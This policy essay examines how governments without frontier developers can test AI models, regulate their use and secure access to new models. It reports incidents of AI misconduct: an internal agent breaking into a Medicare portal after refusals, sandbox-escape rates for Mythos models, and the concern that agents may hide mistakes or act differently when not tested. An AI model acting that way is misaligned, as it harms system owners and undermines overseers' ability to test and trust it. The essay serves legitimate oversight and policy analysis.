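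An open model's test result sets a minimum for what the best closed models can do. If an open model can break into a practice network in May, the best closed models could probably do it in January and can do more now. If the open model fails, the institute learns almost nothing about the closed ones. Either way, the test doesn't show how well a closed model's safeguards work or how the model behaves when acting on its own, since both depend on the company's training and filters.

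AISI warned against extending its estimate of four to seven months to other capabilities, so a government that applied it to biology would be guessing. Caution is warranted even within hacking, because AISI's earlier work found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one kind of task to another. The estimate also assumes good elicitation, and an institute that tested an open model poorly would overestimate the gap.

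For some purposes the delay matters less than it seems. Criminals can strip the safeguards from an open model and run it where no company can see them, so an institute that tests the model when it is released learns about that danger in time. A ministry can also use the delay to prepare. If a system card published in January reports that a closed model can attack industrial control systems, the ministry has perhaps four to seven months to protect its water and power companies before anyone can download a model with similar skills. Dias points out that many applications in poorer countries run on open models, and the institute can test those products in full.

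### Developing countries and domestic testing firms

Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Three-quarters of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run advanced models. Skilled people often leave for better pay abroad.

Data protection laws can also make testing more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use costly techniques to assess AI without breaking local rules on moving personal data. Dias thinks anonymising the data could have protected people just as well for far less money.

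She recommends that a government first work out which risks matter most in its own country. In Southeast Asia that might be fraud, while Pacific island states worry more about the environment and the treatment of indigenous languages. The government can then choose suitable tests, build up skills and computing, set standards, and share the costs with other countries. Richer countries could lend experts or pay for cloud computing, and a planned UN fund for AI could help with both. If money is short, she would begin with areas such as health care, energy and finance, and with checks on whether organisations manage AI responsibly, which need far less computing than tests of models.

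This advice is sensible, but it concerns AI in general and would not by itself produce a team that could test a frontier model. Dias also accepts that many public agencies can't do the work themselves, so she wants governments to support and oversee private testers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri made a similar proposal for Britain in November 2026, after Washington had briefly blocked AISI's early access. They want "sovereign assurance" for critical infrastructure, with domestic firms testing the AI systems used there. AISI would help define the requirements, the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them, and government departments could then buy from a reliable list. Certification would also help firms win private customers.

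The proposal suits Britain, where AI assurance already supports 12,500 jobs. A certified firm couldn't force a developer to share an unreleased model, but it could test the system a power company was about to install, which a foreign institute is unlikely to do. Buyers would have to remember that the certificate covered the firm and not the AI system. In its early work, AISI thought the science was too young for tests to certify that a system was safe.

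Smaller economies would find this harder to copy. One of Dias's interviewees said that in developing countries, mainly companies with international clients have their AI assessed, because of rules such as the EU AI Act. Certification bodies there lack staff and money, and strict professional standards could drive out local testers who learned the work in less conventional ways. Singapore's pilot may be a better starting point, since it gave testing firms real customers before anyone settled the standards.

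### Would more institutes waste talent?

Some of the work that CSIS didn't want small institutes to duplicate is worth repeating. No test can prove that a dangerous ability is absent, so a second team with different methods may find what the first one missed. AISI wrote in its early work of the "immense and compound value" of approaching the problem from several angles. As the largest institute outside the United States, AISI would be among the first to lose staff if others started hiring.

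The objection is much stronger for tests related to biological weapons, where few people have the expertise and a leak could do great harm. A small country has little reason to start there. It could hire ten or twenty people to test open models, write tests in local languages and read foreign reports critically. It could recruit some of them from companies, as Australia is doing, so that it doesn't only take staff from other institutes. Judging by Canada's original budget, such a programme would cost single-digit millions of dollars a year.

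### Does skill bring access?

The evidence that better testers get more access is weak. AISI is probably the most capable institute outside the United States. Yet according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, conceded that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

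Canada got access to Mythos in June, but its testing skills don't seem to have been the reason. The government joined Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, when Anthropic extended it to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Access came through Canada's cyber security centre, not its safety institute, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Using a model to defend a network is different from being invited to judge whether the model is safe.

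A government that builds an institute mainly to win early access will probably be disappointed unless it also has a close alliance with Washington or a law that developers take seriously. Passing such a law could draw threats of tariffs, which Dias notes most developing countries are less able to withstand than the EU, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

What a government can do with any access it gets still depends on its skill. Canada's officials could use OpenAI's protocols because they had an institute to send them to. Solomon has proposed an international board that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, though in December he would not confirm that it would be set up. Skill would matter there too, because countries with their own testers could help choose the tests and question the results,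 while the others would receive the board's reports much as they receive AISI's now.

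## The case for regulating use instead of testing models

A government could regulate how people and organisations in its own country use frontier models instead of trying to find out what the models can do. Hospitals, banks and ministries already have to follow its laws, and it can inspect them without a developer's permission. It could also spend the money a testing programme would cost on defences against misuse of any model.

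Anton Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, makes the main argument for regulating use instead of testing models. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, claims that countries without frontier developers cannot constrain those in other countries, are worse off for trying, and can achieve far more by dealing with how AI spreads through their own societies.

### Leicht's argument

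Leicht sees a country's law about who may sell AI models in its market as an attempt to change how developers build them, because no company will build a separate model for each country. His main example is the EU AI Act. He thinks well of the safety chapter in its Code of Practice but doubts that the EU would enforce it once it became a real burden, since a developer could then call on the US government for help. He also doubts that the Act yields much more information than California's SB 53.

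Leicht believes the time for such laws has passed. Europe's privacy law spread around the world partly because officials and specialists worked out the details before many senior politicians took an interest. Presidents now take an interest in AI, and Leicht expects that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European rules for American AI companies.

Events since January partly support Leicht's prediction. President Trump threatened tariffs in response to a European fine on Google, and the EU has not yet fined anyone under its AI rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the AI Office's requests. Both also told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Leicht could answer that reporting places very little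 burden on a developer. His prediction is about rules that would delay a release or force a change to a model, and the EU hasn't tried to enforce such a rule.

Leicht's claim about the downsides of trying is harder to apply to governments, because he addresses the essay to AI safety advocates and their funders, and many of the downsides he describes affect them. American campaigners have to answer the charge that they are importing European ideas, and campaigners elsewhere lose influence with governments that put the national interest first. A government would lose bargaining power. A country that needs American help with trade or defence can ask for only so much, and Leicht thinks it would be unwise to use up its requests on rules that mostly benefit the rest of the world. He gives no example of a country that has lost bargaining power by seeking an AI rule. The objection is also weaker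 for rules that protect the country's own people, such as a duty to report attacks on its websites.

Leicht expects misuse to do its worst damage early in middle powers, because their governments are less prepared and their richer citizens are attractive targets. He wants those governments to pay for defences and speed up technologies that protect against attacks. He also worries about lost income, because the United States can tax an AI company that replaces American workers, but other countries whose workers lose their jobs to that company mostly can't. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that countries without their own frontier models will by default take on all of the risk and get very little of the benefit. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Ball (2026) therefore urge middle powers to compete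 at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Most of Leicht's advice is about spending and strategy, not regulation. It also doesn't count against testing a model to prepare for attacks, since Leicht is criticizing rules meant to change what developers build. The case for regulating use also depends on the claim that governments already have effective powers over users.

### Powers over suppliers and licensed firms

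Governments have many such powers. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the public bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Brazil's electoral court can act against people who distribute faked campaign material, whichever model produced it. An Australian online-safety standard from 2024 binds companies that supply internet services. In Dubai's financial free zone, the data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems.

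Schwab and colleagues describe the three instruments below, which show how much such powers can achieve. New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, asks the strictest questions. A circular requires its agencies to apply the state's AI Assessment Framework. The 2026 version covers whether staff can shut a system down without resistance, whether the system shows deception, collusion or self-preservation, and limits on the system copying itself. Across all twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found only four provisions on testing whether people can stop or override an AI system, and three of them are in this framework.

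The agency that wants the system does the assessment. Suppose the transport department plans to let an AI agent process licence renewals. Its staff can check that they can stop the agent halfway through a task and cancel its passwords. They will struggle to find out whether it would hide a mistake, because it might do so once in several thousand renewals, or only when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. For that, they will probably have to rely on the developer's system card or an institute's report.

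Japan uses its power as a customer through a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which sets out assessment and testing requirements in check sheets used in procurement. Systems go through verification before they enter service. They go through it again after any major model update, because a vendor can change the product after approval.

The requirements bind only companies that sell to the government, so those companies are likely to supply much of the evidence. A ministry can try out a chatbot on its own documents, but it can't see how the developer tested the underlying model for dangerous abilities. The vendor is also best placed to tell the ministry when the model has been updated. A chief AI officer reports to the ministry on all this but has no power over the developer. The ministry can still refuse to buy, a stronger response than most safety institutes have.

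The United Arab Emirates' central bank relies on its power over the firms it licenses. Its 2026 guidance note covers banks' outside AI suppliers and requires suitably qualified external parties to review the suppliers' cybersecurity every year. It is the only one of these instruments that clearly assigns the test to an independent party. Schwab and colleagues see it as extending to AI the ordinary supplier management that banks already do for payment systems and data centres.

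The review can show whether an intruder could steal customers' data or tamper with the supplier's systems, but not whether the model would mislead a customer or help a fraudster. Reviewers also see only what the supplier gives them access to. A large AI company may well offer every bank the same report, signed by an outside firm that the company chose. Each bank would then be relying on the vendor again.

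All these conditions work better when the seller needs the sale. In May 2026, Leicht predicted in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective". If he is right, a developer with more customers than it can serve will have little reason to fill in a small country's check sheets.

### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's experience in 2026 is a useful test of this option because the country had chosen something close to it. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory controls on high-risk AI and relied on general privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws. The new safety institute got A$30 million and no statutory powers. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI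 Government response* still called established laws the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, had warned that this would not work for AI agents, comparing it to trying "to regulate drones with road rules".

In June, as part of an evaluation, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

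In November, the government released almost 100 pages of messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct who knew what, and when. The breach took place on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Australian date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff record the breach, having found it in a review of past agent runs |
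| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate its impact as low and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

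OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first and had learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Anthropic told the hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such case in Australia.

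None of the powers over users would have prevented this. Services Australia had not bought the agent, so it had nothing to assess, and OpenAI was not acting as its supplier. New South Wales had one of the strictest frameworks in the world for AI that its agencies adopt, but shortly before the hearing OpenAI had to tell the state that it had also been breached.

### Whether security, reporting and liability would do better

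Supporters of this option can answer that testing models at home would not have helped either. The agent was an unreleased internal OpenAI model that Australia had no access to. Even a thorough evaluation would at most have shown that such agents sometimes force their way past a refusal, not which Services Australia portals were vulnerable. On this view, Australia needed better security, a law requiring OpenAI to report quickly, and a way to hold the company responsible.

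The case for better security is strong. The portal was an old system, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". In May, the Australian Government's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* had advised agencies that frontier AI made known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that, according to the advice, agencies didn't need the most advanced models to protect themselves. Repairing the portal would have kept out criminals as well as OpenAI's agent.

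But Australia already had this advice when the agent got in. Two years earlier, auditors had judged Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Good maintenance also can't fix a flaw that nobody knows about. In October several government websites had to go offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

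A reporting law would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had a record of what had happened for at least the last 29 of those days. A strict deadline could have removed most of those 29 days, but it couldn't have helped earlier, when OpenAI apparently didn't know. The government also took nine days to pass the news from Services Australia to its own safety institute, so a law would have to name the office that receives the report.

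Only closer monitoring by the developer could have shortened the first part of the delay. OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said this monitoring let the company report the later New South Wales breach within 48 hours, which is good evidence that the earlier delay was avoidable. But a law requiring such monitoring would regulate how a company in California develops its models, which Leicht says countries like Australia can't do.

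Holding a developer liable can also be difficult. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusions, and after the breach ministers said they would look at whether anyone had broken the law. The federal police later said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Laws against hacking usually assume that someone intended the intrusion, and OpenAI says this one was unintentional.

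A government review therefore suggested considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm after its company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the breach, but they would still have to know that it had happened, and in this case only the company they would be prosecuting knew. A company that expects a prosecution may investigate its old records less thoroughly. The review also proposed looking at legal protection for developers that report incidents and near misses. That protection would have to encourage disclosure without excusing carelessness, and the government hasn't said how it would do that.

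The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but kept the rest of the review secret. The review recommended only that the government "consider" requiring companies to report within a set time, although Prime Minister Anthony Albanese presented this as a firm plan. His government also wants AI companies to keep security controls in place throughout development and to let the safety institute check their models. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

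Australia has kept the local measures and decided that it needs rules for developers too. Leicht's argument depends on whether American companies will obey those rules when doing so becomes expensive, and Australia won't know that for some time. Independent checks during development, such as outside evaluators reading agents' logs, might have caught the agent in June, while a test shortly before release would have come too late.

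### Which risks rules on use can cover

Rules on use work best when the harm comes through a product or organisation in the country, and when the country can tolerate a few failures and learn from them.

| Risk | What a country can do by regulating use | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice or unfair decisions from an AI product | Check the product, restrict it or take it off the market | Faults in the model that local checks don't bring out |
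| Theft of data from an AI supplier | Make banks and ministries review suppliers or change them | Systems that the supplier won't open to reviewers |
| Fraud and hacking by criminals using AI | Prosecute offenders and require banks and utilities to protect themselves | Offenders abroad, and what the model is willing to help with |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Control dangerous materials and laboratories | The knowledge the model gives to its users |
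| An agent that escapes from a developer's tests | Secure local systems, require reports and seek penalties afterwards | The training and monitoring that let it escape |
| A model that its developer can no longer control | Prepare for emergencies | Nearly everything that would prevent it |

A group of 64 experts who examined Australia's laws in 2025 made a similar distinction. They accepted that the medicines regulator should deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. But most found existing law inadequate for all five of the wider threats they assessed, and they ranked access to dangerous capabilities as the most urgent, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the report's own press release. Greg Sadler, the lead author, compared making local businesses responsible for such risks to telling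 drivers to install their own airbags. The experts' estimates of deaths and costs are guesses, but his point doesn't depend on them, because a clinic that uses a chatbot to write letters can't control what the same model tells someone who wants to make a nerve agent.

Laws on use also tend to be enforced late. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, bans on uses of AI were nearly four times as common as bans on what a system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone has done something wrong. Of the 39 absolute bans they found, 27 named no way of detecting a breach. Late enforcement may be tolerable for fake campaign videos, since a court can punish the first offender and deter others, but the first offence with a biological weapon could be a disaster.

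A government that regulates use instead of testing models still needs to know what frontier models can do. For example, an energy regulator deciding whether to give power companies a week or a month to fix known security flaws would want to know how quickly current models can exploit them. If nobody in the country has tested those models, the regulator will have to take the answer from a foreign institute or a system card.

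## Does access to new models last?

A foreign institute can answer such questions only while it keeps receiving new models. AISI is the obvious source for most governments that want an opinion besides Washington's, but it has no legal right to new models. In 2026 it did not receive at least one important model, and the European Union waited months for access to another.

### How voluntary access works

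For each model that AISI tests under its voluntary agreements, AISI and the company have to agree on which version the testers will use, whether its safeguards are on, how long the testing may take and what AISI may say about it afterwards. The company can refuse any of these terms without breaking the law.

Companies usually have reasons to give testers access. AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 that were fixed before release, and a company that works well with testers may hope to avoid stricter laws. These reasons can weaken from one release to the next, and AISI has no statutory power to require access when they do. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records.

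The developer's own government can also stop access, either by issuing a binding order, such as an export control, or by asking the company to hold a model back. A company may lawfully refuse a request, but it risks penalties if it ignores an export control. The US government issued a binding order in June 2026 and, by most accounts, made a request in September.

Late access can be nearly as bad as no access. If a model reaches AISI on the day of its release, customers will have it before the developer can fix any flaws AISI finds. New versions also come quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so an institute that received 5.1 six weeks late would have had about four weeks to test it before 5.2 came out.

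### The EU's negotiations over Mythos

When Anthropic previewed the first Mythos model in April 2026, AISI could test it, but the European Commission could not.

In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had formally asked for Mythos. He also couldn't yet say whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the AI Office or the Commission's digital policy department would use GPT-5.5 Cyber. A developer would reasonably want to know who will use a powerful hacking tool before handing it over.

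Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access to Mythos, and the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The US government complicated those talks in June. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with stricter safeguards, when researchers found a way around them. Washington imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users, according to News.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. The order barred Anthropic from releasing the models to foreign nationals, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June in which one speaker said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to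 act, and a minister said that AISI had used both models before their release to identify risks.

The US government eased the controls at the end of June, but mainly for Americans. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page says the company restored Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. Foreign institutions still didn't know whether they would get access.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic but said that ENISA would not receive Mythos 5.1, the newer version that Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

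The American controls explain only part of the delay, because they can't account for April and May, when AISI had the first Mythos model and the Commission was still holding meetings. Some of the difference probably came from AISI's experience, since Anthropic already knew how AISI's staff worked and how they protected a model. The EU also had to decide who would do the testing while it negotiated for the right to test.

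### Mythos 5.1 and AISI

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received the model, which had caused concern in the British government and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

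American developers had not stopped working with AISI altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and AISI tested Astra beforehand.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter published in September but gave no reason for the exclusion. He added that AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies every day and still had long-standing arrangements to test their models, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

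On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating the latest models. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, and *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI had tested the underlying model beforehand.

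Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. It may have, since Anthropic now lets vetted security teams apply for that version. A good test result for its successor, Mythos 5.2, is little evidence of how 5.1 behaves. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39 percent of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

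AISI could also have tested Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, as a customer once it was on sale. But Fable 5.1's filters block the hacking and biology tasks AISI would most want to try, so the testers would mostly have learned how well the filters worked.

### What is confirmed

Much of the British case comes from anonymous officials, and some parts of it are much better supported than others.

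| Claim | Who said so | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release | AISI's letter, and Anthropic's announcement that only US organisations had the model | Confirmed |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back | Two unnamed people told Politico, and an unnamed British official confirmed it to Bloomberg | Likely, though all three sources are anonymous |
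| AISI missed Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied; Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation | Plausible |
| AISI also missed the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September | ITPro, relying on Politico's report | Unconfirmed |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph, whose report the White House did not immediately confirm to Reuters | Likely, since AISI tested Mythos 5.2 |

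The claim about 22 September comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that day, two days before Politico's story. The article treats the request as covering these models, but neither company had replied to questions. According to The Indian Express, British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

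Narayan's speech is weaker evidence of a reversal than it first appears. He said Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" access, without admitting it had lost any. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and none of the reports said Google had received the request. Firmer evidence came four weeks later with Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic was one of the two companies the White House had reportedly approached.

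### Washington's reasons and the replies

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared new models with partners. A model that is good at finding security flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. American power companies, for example, are safer from foreign attackers if they can use it to repair their networks before anyone abroad has it.

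This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but a weaker one for keeping a model from AISI until after its release, because a small team of British government testers is an unlikely source of attacks on American power companies. British and American organisations also use much of the same software, so both countries could benefit if AISI found a flaw.

The official also said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of Astra is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless American agencies finished testing the model early enough for AISI to test it before release. If so, the policy might change only the order of testing, and a country that relies on AISI would lose little. If Washington applied the policy only to some companies, a government that relies on AISI couldn't predict which models the institute would be unable to test before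 release.

The British government avoided a public quarrel. When an opposition leader asked in the Commons about the withheld model, Prime Minister Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed national security risks and said it could also help keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied privately for a reversal. In his speech he credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He also said he would not accept Britain depending on "technologies it cannot understand or control".

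The Commission was patient too. In May, Regnier argued that the situation showed the EU had been right to pass its AI laws. But the Commission got access to Mythos 5 by negotiating with Anthropic, and it has not said it used those laws to demand access.

The reported reversal covered only Britain, and Bloomberg described the result as preferential access. Most other governments could not expect the same treatment, because they lack AISI's record and Britain's ties with Washington.

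### How the five views fared

Supporters of relying on foreign institutes expect access to last because developers and governments both gain from it. AISI's return to testing after a short interruption supports this view. But for at least part of the interruption, no government outside the United States could test Mythos 5.1 for itself. CAISI was the other possible source of test results, and it is part of the US government, which had reportedly asked for the delay.

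Britain had the first Mythos model in April, though it has no power to compel developers, while the EU, which has the strongest AI law of any jurisdiction, got its first Mythos model in September. Those who favour legal duties on developers argue that a law should make access more dependable than goodwill does, and so far this comparison points the other way. But the AI Office had been able to enforce its powers for only about five weeks by September, so the comparison tests the law's bargaining value more than the law itself. Other governments would learn much more from a case in which a developer resisted a formal demand for access.

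Access for independent auditors grew while AISI's shrank. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host evaluators in the same month, and METR also tested Mythos 5.2. A rule that keeps models from foreigners is less likely to affect an American auditor, but Apollo Research's team in London could be as exposed as AISI. A government that wants protection against another order like June's would therefore do better with an American auditor, though the auditor's report would then depend on American law.

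These events give little support to the idea that domestic testing skill brings access. AISI's skill didn't get it access to Mythos 5.1. It may have helped the institute regain access quickly, but so may Britain's alliance with Washington, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. Advocates of domestic testing have a stronger case with open-weight models, because nobody can take back a model that an institute has already downloaded.

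The US government restricted access to frontier AI within weeks of Anton Leicht's prediction that such access would become scarce, so those who would regulate how AI is used instead of testing models can say they expected this. But the June order also hurt their approach, because Anthropic cut off Fable 5 for ordinary customers as well as testers. A hospital that had built a service on that model would have lost it for weeks, however well its government regulated doctors' use of it.

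### What would settle the question

A statute would give an institute a right of access to models that no company could withdraw. The British government moved towards this in October, when it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith's opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

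The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or ban a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. AISI would supply the technical evidence. Keeping the two separate might help AISI stay on good terms with the companies, because it wouldn't be the body that punished them.

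How much a statute would help depends on who is blocking access. If a developer is reluctant, a legal duty with large fines may be enough. If Washington only asks a developer to wait, as it reportedly did in September, the developer could answer that British law requires it to share the model. But if Washington imposes an export control, as it did in June, the developer would have to break one country's law or stop selling in Britain. Most developers would probably obey their home government. A smaller country would have less leverage and gain even less from such a statute.

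Only an agreement that included the United States could deal with an order like June's. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20's leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. One of his four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. As announced, this principle leaves open whether those experts may be foreign and whether a government may keep a model from them. Any compact would need a promise on both points to protect access, and Trump has so far rejected calls for a coordinated global approach to regulating AI.

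Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A country that accepts will gain skilled help, but it will be as unsure as AISI of getting access to the next model.

Without a statute or treaty, other governments will have to judge whether access lasts by what happens at each release. AISI's test of Mythos 5.2 is a good sign, but it covers only one release. If AISI had a one in four chance of not receiving a given model, it would still receive five in a row about 24 percent of the time and ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. Such runs are even weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because it treats releases as independent, while a single decision in Washington can affect several at once. The most useful evidence would be a model that worried the US government as much as Mythos 5 did and still reached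 AISI before its release.

Outsiders can't currently keep a reliable count of how often AISI fails to get access to new models. The public learned from a newspaper that AISI had missed Mythos 5.1. In a letter of 7 September titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that examined AI safety, complained that his committee had been trying to arrange a meeting with AISI since July (Byrne, 2026). AISI could publish the date it received each model, the version it tested and the date of release. It would need the developers' consent for some of this, but a foreign ministry could then see how often AISI's access had failed before deciding how much to rely on it.

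## Can a country check a result it did not produce?

Even if AISI receives every new model on time, a ministry abroad will see only what the institute publishes. How far the ministry should trust the findings depends partly on how much its own staff can check. Four things have to be true before a test result is a good basis for a decision:

- The testers ran the test as they describe it.
- The test measured the ability they say it measured.
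- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- The judgement about risk follows from the results.

Someone who has only the published report can usually check whether the judgement follows from the results, and can partly check whether the test measured the right ability. They may be able to tell that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, but they can never confirm that the testers succeeded. They mostly have to trust that the testers did what they describe.

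### Reading one report closely

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) is a good test case for this question because the institute was frank about the limits of its hacking tests. The report describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which a model has to take over in 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

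A reader can't confirm that there were exactly ten attempts or that staff set each one up properly. AISI has little reason to invent results, so mistakes are the bigger worry. For example, a table of scores would not have revealed the misconfigured tests that gave Claude real internet access. Finding such a mistake requires the full logs or a second run of the test, and outsiders can freely rerun a test only on an open-weight model.

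A country can more easily judge what the test measured because AISI explains how its network differs from a real one. Nobody defends the test network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks that it already has a way into. Mythos Preview failed to take over a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. A power company might find that reassuring, but the failure is poor evidence about industrial systems because the model got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary IT. A one-line summary that left this out would probably have misled the company.

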